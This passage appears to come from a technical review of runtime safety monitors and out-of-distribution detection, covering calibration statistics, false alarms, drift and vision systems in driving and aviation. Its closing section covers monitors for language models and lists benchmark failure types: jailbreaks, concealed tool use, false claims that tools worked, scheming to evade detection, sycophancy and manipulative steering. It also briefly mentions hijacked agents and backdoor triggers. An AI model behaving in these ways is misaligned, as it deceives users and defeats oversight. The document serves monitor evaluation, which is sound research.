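$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

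and raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration photographs of traffic signs, and only one scores higher than the new image. Then $p = (1+1)/100 = 0.02$, and a monitor with $\alpha = 0.05$ flags the image. This monitor flags any image that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score.

The proof that this limits false alarms is short. Suppose the new image is an ordinary sign, and the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The new image's score is then equally likely to be the highest of the 100, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Without ties, $p$ is that rank divided by 100, so $p \le 0.05$ exactly when the new image is in the top five, which has probability 5/100. In general,

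$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties can only make $p$ larger, which makes false alarms rarer.

The proof does not depend on how good the detector is or what the OOD inputs look like, so the guarantee does not limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. A detector that assigns random scores also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it misses 95% of OOD inputs. Detector A, which usually scored foreign signs below ordinary ones, would have the same guarantee and accept nearly all the foreign signs.

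The smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a monitor with $\alpha = 0.05$ needs at least 19 calibration inputs before it can flag anything. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 9,999.

The calibration inputs must also not have been used to train the network. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds for a nearest-neighbour detector on 96 combinations of network and dataset, aiming for 10% false alarms. The false alarm rate was 10.0% when the thresholds were set on held-out ID data and 19.4% when they were set on the training data.

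### An unlucky calibration set

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that a company with one expensive dataset wants to know how its own monitor will behave. If the scores have no ties, the real false-alarm rate for a given calibration set follows a known distribution:

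$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\ n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor.$$

With 99 calibration inputs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the false-alarm rate averages 5% across calibration sets, but 44% of sets give a higher rate, and about one in ten gives more than 8%. With 9,999 inputs, the standard deviation of the rate falls from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) tested the formula for this variation by splitting 530,000 house-number images into 53 calibration sets. The rates varied much as the formula predicts.

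An engineer can use a stricter cut-off to guard against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set. With 99 calibration inputs, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the monitor may only flag inputs with $p \le 0.02$. The average false-alarm rate is then 2%, but the monitor misses more OOD inputs.

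Novello and colleagues apply the same caution to benchmark scores. They replace every false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with an upper bound, set so that all the bounds hold at once with 99% probability ($\delta = 0.01$), and recompute the area under the curve. The AUROC often drops by more than one percentage point. On near-OOD inputs, it falls from 90.7% to 89.69% for nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 and from 83.3% to 81.85% for maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-200.

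That is more than the margin by which many new detectors beat old ones. But the correction lowers most scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changes the order. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, the top four detectors are within 0.4 points of one another and stay in the same order after the correction. The correction also accounts only for random variation in which ID images were sampled. It treats the detection rate on the OOD images as exact and doesn't address whether those were the right images to test on.

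### Most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that keeps to its 5% can be hard to live with if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of those. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, the general formula is

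$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{Det}}{\pi\,\mathrm{Det} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA}}.$$

Catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise the precision only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050. That would require more than a thousand calibration inputs and a detector that still catches 95% of OOD inputs at that higher threshold.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for detectors that look for language-model agents an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were real when attackers had hijacked 2% of the runs. When they had hijacked 0.1% of the runs, 0.4% of its alerts were real, or about one in 250. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the attack rate, because the detectors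 flagged difficult harmless runs more often than routine ones.

One remedy is to run the check only where problems are more likely or more serious. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting some checks to high-value decisions, which can raise the share of real attacks among the cases checked.

Another option is to control the share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues include in their software, sorts the p-values of $m$ inputs from smallest to largest. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share of false alarms at most $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

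The procedure needs many calibration inputs when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a batch of 1,000 is OOD and $\alpha = 0.1$, the procedure can flag that input on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001, which again takes 9,999 calibration inputs. A car also can't wait for the next 999 images before it reacts to the current one. Some versions of the procedure test one input at a time, but they flag even fewer inputs.

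### What a test without misses proves

To put an upper bound on the miss rate, a tester needs OOD inputs. If the true miss rate is $m$ and the tests are independent, the probability of no misses in $n$ tests is $(1-m)^n$. With 1,000 tests and a miss rate of 0.3%, that probability is about 5%. So a tester who sees no misses in 1,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.3%. The exact 95% bound after $n$ tests with no misses is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$.

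The bound applies only to the population the test images came from. If 950 of the 1,000 test images showed cats and 50 showed foreign road signs, the bound for foreign signs alone is 5.8%. The bound is also valid only if nobody used these images to choose the threshold.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that such bounds rarely carry over from image datasets to the real world. People who build datasets usually choose some classes and fill them with pictures from search engines or their own cameras, so the result isn't a random sample of anything, and making it larger doesn't fix this. Goldman and Tsotsos allow a few exceptions, such as every X-ray image from one hospital over a year, provided that the images change little from year to year.

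An engineer can come close to that standard for false alarms by recording what the car's own camera sees on many drives. Doing the same for misses is much harder. If 1 image in 1,000 is OOD, collecting a fair sample of 1,000 OOD images requires recording about a million images, and someone has to find the OOD ones without relying on the detector.

Even a fair sample of 1,000 would be too small to show that a monitor meets strict safety targets. Goldman and Tsotsos list the international limits for parts that a system needs only occasionally. These range from 1 failure in 10 uses at the lowest safety level to 1 in 10,000 at the highest. If each OOD input counts as one use of the monitor, a bound of 0.3% meets the second of the four levels, whose limit is 1 in 100. Showing that the monitor meets the highest level would take about 30,000 tests without a miss.

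### Video frames are not separate tests

Frames from one drive share weather, camera and route, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten thousand frames from ten drives can therefore carry little more information than ten independent inputs, and they are not exchangeable with frames from tomorrow's drive. Tests of the miss rate have the same problem. If 1,000 OOD frames show only ten different foreign signs, it is safer to count them as ten tests, which raises the bound on the miss rate from 0.3% to 26%.

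False alarms also cluster. An average rate of 5% could mean one isolated false alarm in every 20 frames or one drive in 20 with a false alarm on every frame, and passengers would experience the two very differently.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by calibrating on whole runs of a two-armed robot. The method smooths the scores of each normal run over time and uses the maximum as that run's calibration score. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so it doesn't matter how similar the frames within a run are. With $\alpha = 0.05$, on average at most one normal run in 20 sets off an alarm.

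This guarantee is probably more useful to an operator, but it requires a higher threshold. In the earlier two-Gaussian model with $d = 4$, a threshold of 1.645 misses 1% of OOD frames. If each run had 1,000 independent frames, limiting false alarms to one run in 20 would require a threshold of 3.88, which misses 45%. Real frames are correlated, so the threshold should increase by less. An unfamiliar object also often stays in view for several frames, which gives the monitor several chances to detect it.

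### When ordinary inputs change

Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings also break the guarantee. In the two-Gaussian model with the threshold at 1.645, if winter weather raises the ordinary scores by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. If the ordinary scores fall by the same amount, the rate drops to 1.6%, but the monitor misses more OOD inputs if their scores have fallen too.

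Drift in the inputs can make a threshold unreliable even when the detector still works. *SpecGuard* (2026), a monitor for hidden triggers in language models, uses a score that averaged 0.68 on ordinary summarisation tasks and 0.83 on maths problems. In all four kinds of task tested, inputs with a trigger averaged far lower than ordinary ones, so the engineer could keep the detector and reset the threshold using representative inputs.

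If the ordinary inputs have changed only in how often each kind occurs, weights can correct the calibration. Let $w(x)$ be the density of $x$ in deployment divided by its density in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

$$p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge s} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 calibration images show snow but half of all winter images do, each snowy image gets a weight of 10 and each dry one about 0.53. The 50 snowy images then carry half the total weight, so the threshold depends heavily on them. Weighting can't help if the calibration set contains no snow. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that engineers usually have to estimate the weights, and then the exact guarantee is lost.

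A second monitor can watch for drift, but ordinary drift tests are prone to false alarms when repeated daily. In simulated 30-day cycles, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one common measure, the population stability index, frequently raised false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 inputs.

Conformal martingales avoid this build-up by treating the test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each input by, for example, $\tfrac12 p^{-1/2}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The alarm goes off when the money reaches 100 units. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability of this *ever* happening is at most 1%. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 unit into 125 and set off the alarm. The bound requires each p-value to be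 valid given the earlier ones, which a fixed calibration set doesn't ensure.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the bets with weights so that the system adapts to mild changes and raises an alarm only for severe ones. In one example, simulated data can stand for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults, who were well represented in the training data, caused no alarm, but a shift towards much older patients did. The full method also needs the true label for each input, such as whether the patient developed sepsis, and these labels are seldom available for the objects a car passes.

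Without labels, no method can always tell whether ordinary inputs have changed or OOD inputs have started to arrive. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce the same scores. Suppose the old threshold flagged 10% of ordinary inputs. In the first situation, 5% of inputs are now OOD, and their scores are distributed like the top 10% of ordinary scores. In the second, every input is ordinary, but high scores have become more common by the same amount.

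In both situations, 14.5% of all inputs score above the old threshold (5% plus 10% of the remaining 95%). A method that uses only the scores must set the same new threshold in both. To keep false alarms at 10% when every input is ordinary, it can flag only 10 of every 14.5 high-scoring inputs, or 69%. In the other situation, it therefore catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs, all of which the old threshold would have caught.

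Balachandran also proposes a method that sets the threshold from recent unlabelled inputs, allowing for the OOD inputs among them. In 1,695 tests where the old calibration gave too many false alarms, the method reduced the false-alarm rate to 4.2% on average, against a target of 10%. Its detection rate was typically about two thirds of that achieved with a threshold set on held-out ID data. The tests used the gap between training and held-out data as a stand-in for drift, so they are weak evidence about a camera that ages over several years. Labels for even a few hundred recent images would help an engineer tell a snowy month from a stream of unfamiliar signs.

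## Does a good detection score mean a safe system?

A calibrated threshold limits how often a monitor flags ordinary inputs, but the safety of a car's passengers depends on whether the car acts on a wrong prediction. A model can label an unusual input correctly and still mislabel an ordinary one. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that OOD detection is the wrong target for a safety monitor.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

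A safety monitor is meant to stop errors before the rest of the system acts on them. If a car's vision system mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, the danger is the same whether or not the image resembled the training data.

Classifiers get some in-distribution inputs wrong. A traffic-sign classifier with 95% accuracy on held-out images mislabels one ordinary sign in 20. A perfect OOD detector accepts all of these images because they are in-distribution, so it lets the wrong labels through.

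Classifiers also get some OOD inputs right. In the brightness experiment, the ResNet-34 correctly classified 55% of the images that Guérin and colleagues count as OOD, and a perfect OOD detector would discard those correct answers along with the wrong ones. This can't happen with unknown classes, because the classifier always gets them wrong.

OOD detection is therefore only a proxy for error detection, even if everybody agreed on where "in-distribution" ends. The direct task is out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection. Write $\Omega(x)$ for the correct answer to an input $x$ and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, and the perfect OMS monitor accepts exactly those:

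$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}, \qquad m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The perfect OOD monitor is defined the same way, with the set of in-distribution inputs in place of $D_f$. That definition doesn't depend on the model, so the perfect OOD monitor stays the same even if the classifier is replaced with a much worse one.

The argument is hard to fault, and OMS detection is a better way to score monitors, but it sets a very high standard and is not an easier problem to solve. Suppose a classifier has only two classes and every input belongs to one of them. Switching the answer whenever a perfect OMS monitor raised an alarm would then make the classifier perfect, which nobody should expect on a difficult task.

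### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier gets 1,000 ordinary images, of which it misreads 50, and 500 images of unknown classes, all of which it gets wrong. That makes 550 errors. A perfect OOD detector catches 500 of them, or 91%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs belongs to unknown classes and the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is $e$, the share of errors caught is

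$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e}.$$

| Unknown-class images per 1,000 ordinary ones | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 91% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 51 | 2% |

The detector is perfect in every row. If unknown objects are as rare as in the last row, nearly all the errors are on ordinary signs, and the detector would catch 91% of errors only if the classifier misread no more than about one ordinary sign in 10,000.

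Guérin and colleagues measured the same effect on real images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three of these sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarially altered images. They used two networks for each of the 27 pairs, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which set each image came from, they could simulate the decisions of a perfect OOD detector without building one.

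On the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall of errors was below 0.93, so in a typical test it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was lower on tests with changed conditions and on tests with attacks. Recall also depends on the mix of images, as in the table, and would be much lower if the new classes were rarer.

Precision also fell when the OOD images had familiar classes, because the classifier still labels many of these images correctly. The ResNet-34 makes about 630 errors on the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 test images and about 4,480 on the same images brightened by a factor of 3. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the brightened images and none of the originals. It would catch 88% of the errors, but more than half of the answers it rejected would be correct.

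### Why the ranking of monitors changes

Real detectors are worse than the simulated one at OOD detection, but some of their apparent mistakes are useful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that all of them separated OOD images from correctly classified images much better than from misclassified ones. OOD tests count flagged misclassifications as false alarms, as Zhu and colleagues complained, so detectors that flag many misclassified images rank higher when they are scored on catching errors instead.

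Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in pairs across their 54 tests, checking statistically whether one monitor in each pair was consistently better. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly had the highest recall for errors, but it did not stand out as much for OOD inputs. The benefit of ReAct's cap on activations was also easiest to see when errors were the target. One weakness is that every monitor except the box monitor used the threshold that gave the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which an engineer can't know before deployment.

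Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) independently reach much the same view in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They complain that many papers state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but instead test whether a score separates two datasets. They also warn against scoring error detection by AUROC alone, because some methods change the classifier. Such a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

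Their preferred measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier's answers to five inputs, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rate is 0 if the monitor accepts one or two inputs, 1/3 if it accepts three, 1/4 for four and 2/5 for all five. The average is 0.20. A second classifier gets three of the five wrong but gives those three the lowest confidence. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 1, compared with 0.83 for the first, but its average error rate is 0.29. The measure correctly ranks the first classifier higher, because its accepted answers are wrong less often.

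Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from several research fields on image corruptions, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Maximum softmax probability, the oldest baseline in OOD detection, performed best overall. This fits the explanation above, since its OOD score also rises for ambiguous ordinary images.

Even the best monitor in a comparison can miss most errors. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set the thresholds of several feature-based monitors so that they accepted 90% of correctly classified ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the monitors caught between 5% and 24% of misclassified ordinary test images. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught 10%, so the weakest monitor did worse than chance. On German traffic signs, the range was 22% to 50%.

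Hashemi and colleagues also showed the German classifier Chinese traffic signs. Their best monitor, which clusters the feature vectors and sets a range for each feature within each cluster, caught 63% of the signs that the classifier got wrong. Without the clustering, it caught 36%.

Leaving misclassified images out of a monitor's training data can help it catch the classifier's errors. A monitor usually learns what is normal from the whole training set, including images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues' ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a few such outliers can considerably enlarge the box that a box monitor treats as normal. Leaving these images out raised a simple box monitor's average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals. The gain is small, but the change adds no computation at run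 time.

### Why OOD tests are still worth running

A tester can count errors only on images with known correct answers, and these are images that somebody thought to collect. Low error on them is weak evidence of how well a system will handle unforeseen inputs. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a study in which classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did much worse on new test sets, even though the researchers had collected the new images the same way as the originals. A monitor's measured ability to catch errors could drop just as easily on new images.

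An error test without OOD images can also be badly misleading. Suppose a monitor catches all 50 misread signs among the 1,000 ordinary images but accepts all 500 images of unknown classes. Its recall is 100% on the ordinary images alone, but 9% (50 of 550 errors) when the test includes both sets.

It can also make sense to reject some OOD inputs that the model gets right. If a classifier correctly reads a sign in fog unlike any in its training data, an engineer still has little reason to trust it with the next sign. A cautious engineer might therefore want the input rejected, but an error test counts that rejection against the detector.

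The disagreement is narrower than the title of Guérin and colleagues' paper suggests. They recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection, which they note is rare in papers on the subject. Hashemi and colleagues agree that monitors should detect errors, but think OOD detection may be a valuable proxy. It is sensible to test a monitor on both OOD and ordinary images, score it on how well it detects the model's errors, and report results separately for new classes, changed conditions and ordinary inputs.

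### From errors to accidents

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that misreading a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 20 km/h is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit. They propose measuring what happens to the whole system after each prediction.

Let $R^S(x)$ be the total safety of everything that follows input $x$, and $R^M(x)$ the system's progress with its mission. The subscript $f$ stands for the model alone, $(f,m)$ for the model with a monitor, and $f^*$ for an ideal model that is always right. Averaged over the inputs the system will meet, the three measures are

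$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big],\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big],\\
\text{availability cost} &= \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, each accepted error reduces safety by one unit and each rejected correct answer reduces progress by one unit. The perfect OOD detector from the 1,500-image example then has a safety gain of 500/1,500 = 0.33, a residual hazard of 0.03 and no availability cost.

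A monitor's results on a simple test can differ greatly from what happens on the road. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car on a city street where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. An object detector looked for pedestrians and triggered the brakes. A monitor checked the camera image's contrast and whether the detected objects were consistent between frames, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

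| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and stopped cars | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

When evaluated frame by frame, the monitor removes three quarters of the hazard and barely reduces availability, but in the simulated street it prevents half of the accidents and reduces availability by 80%.

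The loss of availability is so different because a single false alarm ends the journey. If 6.5% of frames set off false alarms independently, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames. The accident figures rest on few cases, since 15% of 53 runs is eight accidents, and the monitor prevented four of them. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes braking look more effective than it would be on a real street.

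*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to another driving monitor and also warns that unnecessary interventions make the perception system less available.

### When the fallback is dangerous

Stopping may be a reasonable fallback on a slow city street, but a car on a motorway must still stay in its lane and avoid other vehicles after the monitor rejects the camera's output. If a human driver takes five seconds to take over, a car at 120 km/h travels about 167 metres before then. Braking hard in the lane risks a collision from behind. A workable fallback needs another source of information for those seconds, such as radar, and that source must work in the conditions that caused the alarm.

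Guerin and colleagues also tested a case in which a wrong rejection is dangerous. A drone that has lost track of its position photographs the ground, and a network labels every pixel as road, building, tree and so on. The drone then looks for a circular landing zone without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each candidate again at full resolution and rejects any zone where it finds a forbidden pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

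The monitor was tested on 420 images, including some with added fog, blur and other disturbances. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers counted unsafe candidate landing zones, but about a third when they scored the place where the drone would come down. Only the second score accounts for wrong rejections, which matter because rejecting a good zone may leave the drone with no better option than deploying its parachute over a road. On some images, the monitor made the landing less safe than it would have been without it.

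A simple calculation shows when a monitor improves safety. Let $h_E$ be the probability of an accident after the system accepts a wrong answer, and $h_F$ the probability of an accident after it switches to the fallback. Assume that accepting a right answer is safe. Let TP and FP be the numbers of wrong and right answers that the monitor rejects. The monitor removes $\mathrm{TP} \cdot h_E$ expected accidents and adds $(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}) \cdot h_F$, so it improves safety only if

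$$\frac{\mathrm{TP}}{\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}} > \frac{h_F}{h_E}.$$

The left-hand side is the precision of the alarms. In the earlier example with one OOD input in 1,000, only 1.9% of the alarms were real. If only the real alarms prevent errors, the fallback has to be more than 50 times safer than acting on a wrong answer. Pulling over on an empty street might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably wouldn't.

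### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the same three measures to a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. They ran three monitors one after another.

The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the designers built the system for. It gets these values from other instruments and does not use the image. The second, called the OOD monitor, computes the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges of each image, and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The third, called the OMS monitor, is a box monitor on the network's last layer, built only from correct detections.

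The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The first two columns of results below show the published safety gain and availability cost as shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
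|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions (ODD) | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance (OOD) | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes (OMS) | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of the separate ones. Together they reject about half of the errors, but they also reject 41% of all images. The errors they remove amount to 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number of images were rejected at random, so the error rate among the accepted images hardly falls. Most of the improvement over random rejection comes from the box monitor, which has nearly twice the safety gain of random rejection at the same rate. The other two do little better than chance on these images.

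The scoring is partly unfair to the ODD monitor, which has to reject images taken outside the agreed operating conditions even when the network is right, and is penalised for each such rejection. The test for a correct prediction was also strict. The predicted runway's overlap with the true one had to be at least 70% of the total area the two covered. But precision does matter here. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that an error of more than two pixels in the position of a runway corner can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

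In a second test, Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, frosted blur, fog or noise to the same images, at three strengths. The monitor of image appearance now removed far more of the hazard. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the monitor rejected every one. But under the weakest noise, it also rejected nearly all of the 68% of images that the network still got right. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in six of these errors.

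Under the strongest noise, where the other monitor did well, the box monitor rejected only 6% of the network's errors but 46% of its correct outputs. It probably missed so many errors because the network often found no runway at all. The box monitor checks the features of each detected object, so it has nothing to check when the network detects nothing.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the system with these monitors is available too little of the time for safety-critical use. When the three monitors are used together, 24% of their rejections catch an error. By the condition above, they therefore make landings safer only if the fallback is less than about a quarter as dangerous as acting on a wrong runway position. Handing control to a pilot who can take over in time may well meet that condition. The monitors are also simple, chosen to illustrate the framework, so better ones could change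 the result.

### What standards and safety engineers ask of a monitor

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers parts that fail, while ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that behave unsafely although nothing is broken. A classifier that misreads a foreign sign is working as designed, so *Trust Your Generator* (2024) places OMS detection under ISO 21448. To its authors' knowledge, no standard prescribes a particular method for it. For the response to an alarm, the paper borrows from ISO 26262's treatment of hardware failures, which requires the system to move to a safe state and let the operator keep control.

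According to Valentin and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning lists three things to monitor at run time: the model's input, its output and its internal "situation representation". They see the third as the main gap and propose a monitor that checks whether the network has found enough features that matter for the task, such as runway edges, rather than haze or colour. They call an image without enough of these features out-of-model-scope. This use of the term is different because the network could still be right about such an image. Their monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial test set, but this doesn't show how many landing errors it would prevent.

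*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends that run-time monitors for autonomous systems cover sensor data, context, data flow, the model itself (including its delays) and the model's conclusions. An OOD detector for single images covers only part of this list.

Reliability targets for aircraft and road vehicles are far stricter than anything in the experiments above. For large passenger aircraft, Valentin and colleagues give a target of at most one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. For road vehicles, Goldman and Tsotsos give one failure in 100 million driving hours. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 17.7% in the table, because an error on one image doesn't necessarily make the vehicle fail. But to meet either target, the rest of the system would have to keep nearly all of those errors from causing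 a failure.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, translate such targets into requirements on the region of inputs a detector accepts. The region should lie entirely inside the specified operating domain, so if the car isn't meant to drive in snow, the detector must reject snowy images. It should also lie inside the region where the network is certain of its answer. Because a network can be overconfident, they suggest testing certainty by making small random changes to the input and checking whether the answer stays the same. Where the network is certain, its error rate must be below a fixed limit.

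These requirements are easier to test than a general ability to recognise unusual inputs. An engineer can collect images that the detector accepts and count the network's errors among them. If the network makes no errors on 3,000 independent accepted images, then by the rule from the previous section, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on accepted images is at most about 0.1%.

The requirements have one serious omission, because a detector that rejects every input meets them all. Cheng and colleagues count the answer "uncertain" as correct, which makes sense only if the system has a safe fallback. An engineer therefore also needs to set a minimum for how many ordinary inputs the detector accepts, and to estimate how dangerous the fallback is.

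They also suggest that a manufacturer collect the test images by first selling the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature, with a human driving in all kinds of weather. The fleet then records natural images from outside the future operating domain, and engineers can check whether the detector rejects them before the car drives itself. Some limits are unsuitable for an image detector. If the car may drive itself only in Munich, a detector is unlikely to distinguish a street there from one in another German city, and a satellite positioning receiver would work better.

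## Do the same problems appear in monitors of language models?

Operators of language models often add a guard model, a second model trained on labelled conversations to judge whether a new conversation is unsafe. Guard models have the same weakness as the traffic-sign classifier, because they return a probability for any conversation, even when the assistant fails in a way that no training example showed. An OOD detector might catch such a failure because the conversation is unlike the training data, but testing this requires knowing what the training data contain.

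Whether the same problems appear is much harder to know for a language model than for an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 network learns from 50,000 images that anyone can look through. A language model first learns to predict text from a large part of the internet (pre-training), then learns from further examples to follow instructions and avoid harm (post-training). The available guard models have also learned from vast collections of safety examples. A tester who wanted a failure that was new to these models would have to discover one, and developers would probably add it to the next version's training data.

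In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training their own monitors on a restricted set of examples. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations. One language model wrote responses with different levels of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. The researchers left seven kinds of failure out of the training set and used them for testing.

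| Held-out failure | What the assistant does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised request | 583 |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or non-existent function worked | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool use | Runs a function and conceals it from the user | 1,488 |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 |
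| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 |
| Controlling | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 1,499 |

In the top four sets, the prompts differ from those in training. In the other three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, and only the responses are unusual.

In MOOD, "out-of-distribution" therefore means only that the failures are absent from the monitor's post-training data. The underlying model has surely read about flattery and insecure code during pre-training. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly from post-training. That assumption seems reasonable, and it's hard to see how else anyone could run a controlled test.

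They also checked for leaks by having a language model judge look for each kind of failure in samples of the training data. The judge reported a match for "controlling" in 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations, and for each of the other six failures in at most 2.9%. They attributed most of the matches to mistakes by the judge. Still, the guard model catches "controlling" most often, so its training data may include some real examples of that failure.

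### How the monitors score a conversation

The guard model is a pre-trained language model with a classification layer added at the end. It outputs a logit that is higher when the conversation is more likely to be unsafe. Feng and colleagues combine the guard model with two OOD detectors that learn only from the safe training conversations.

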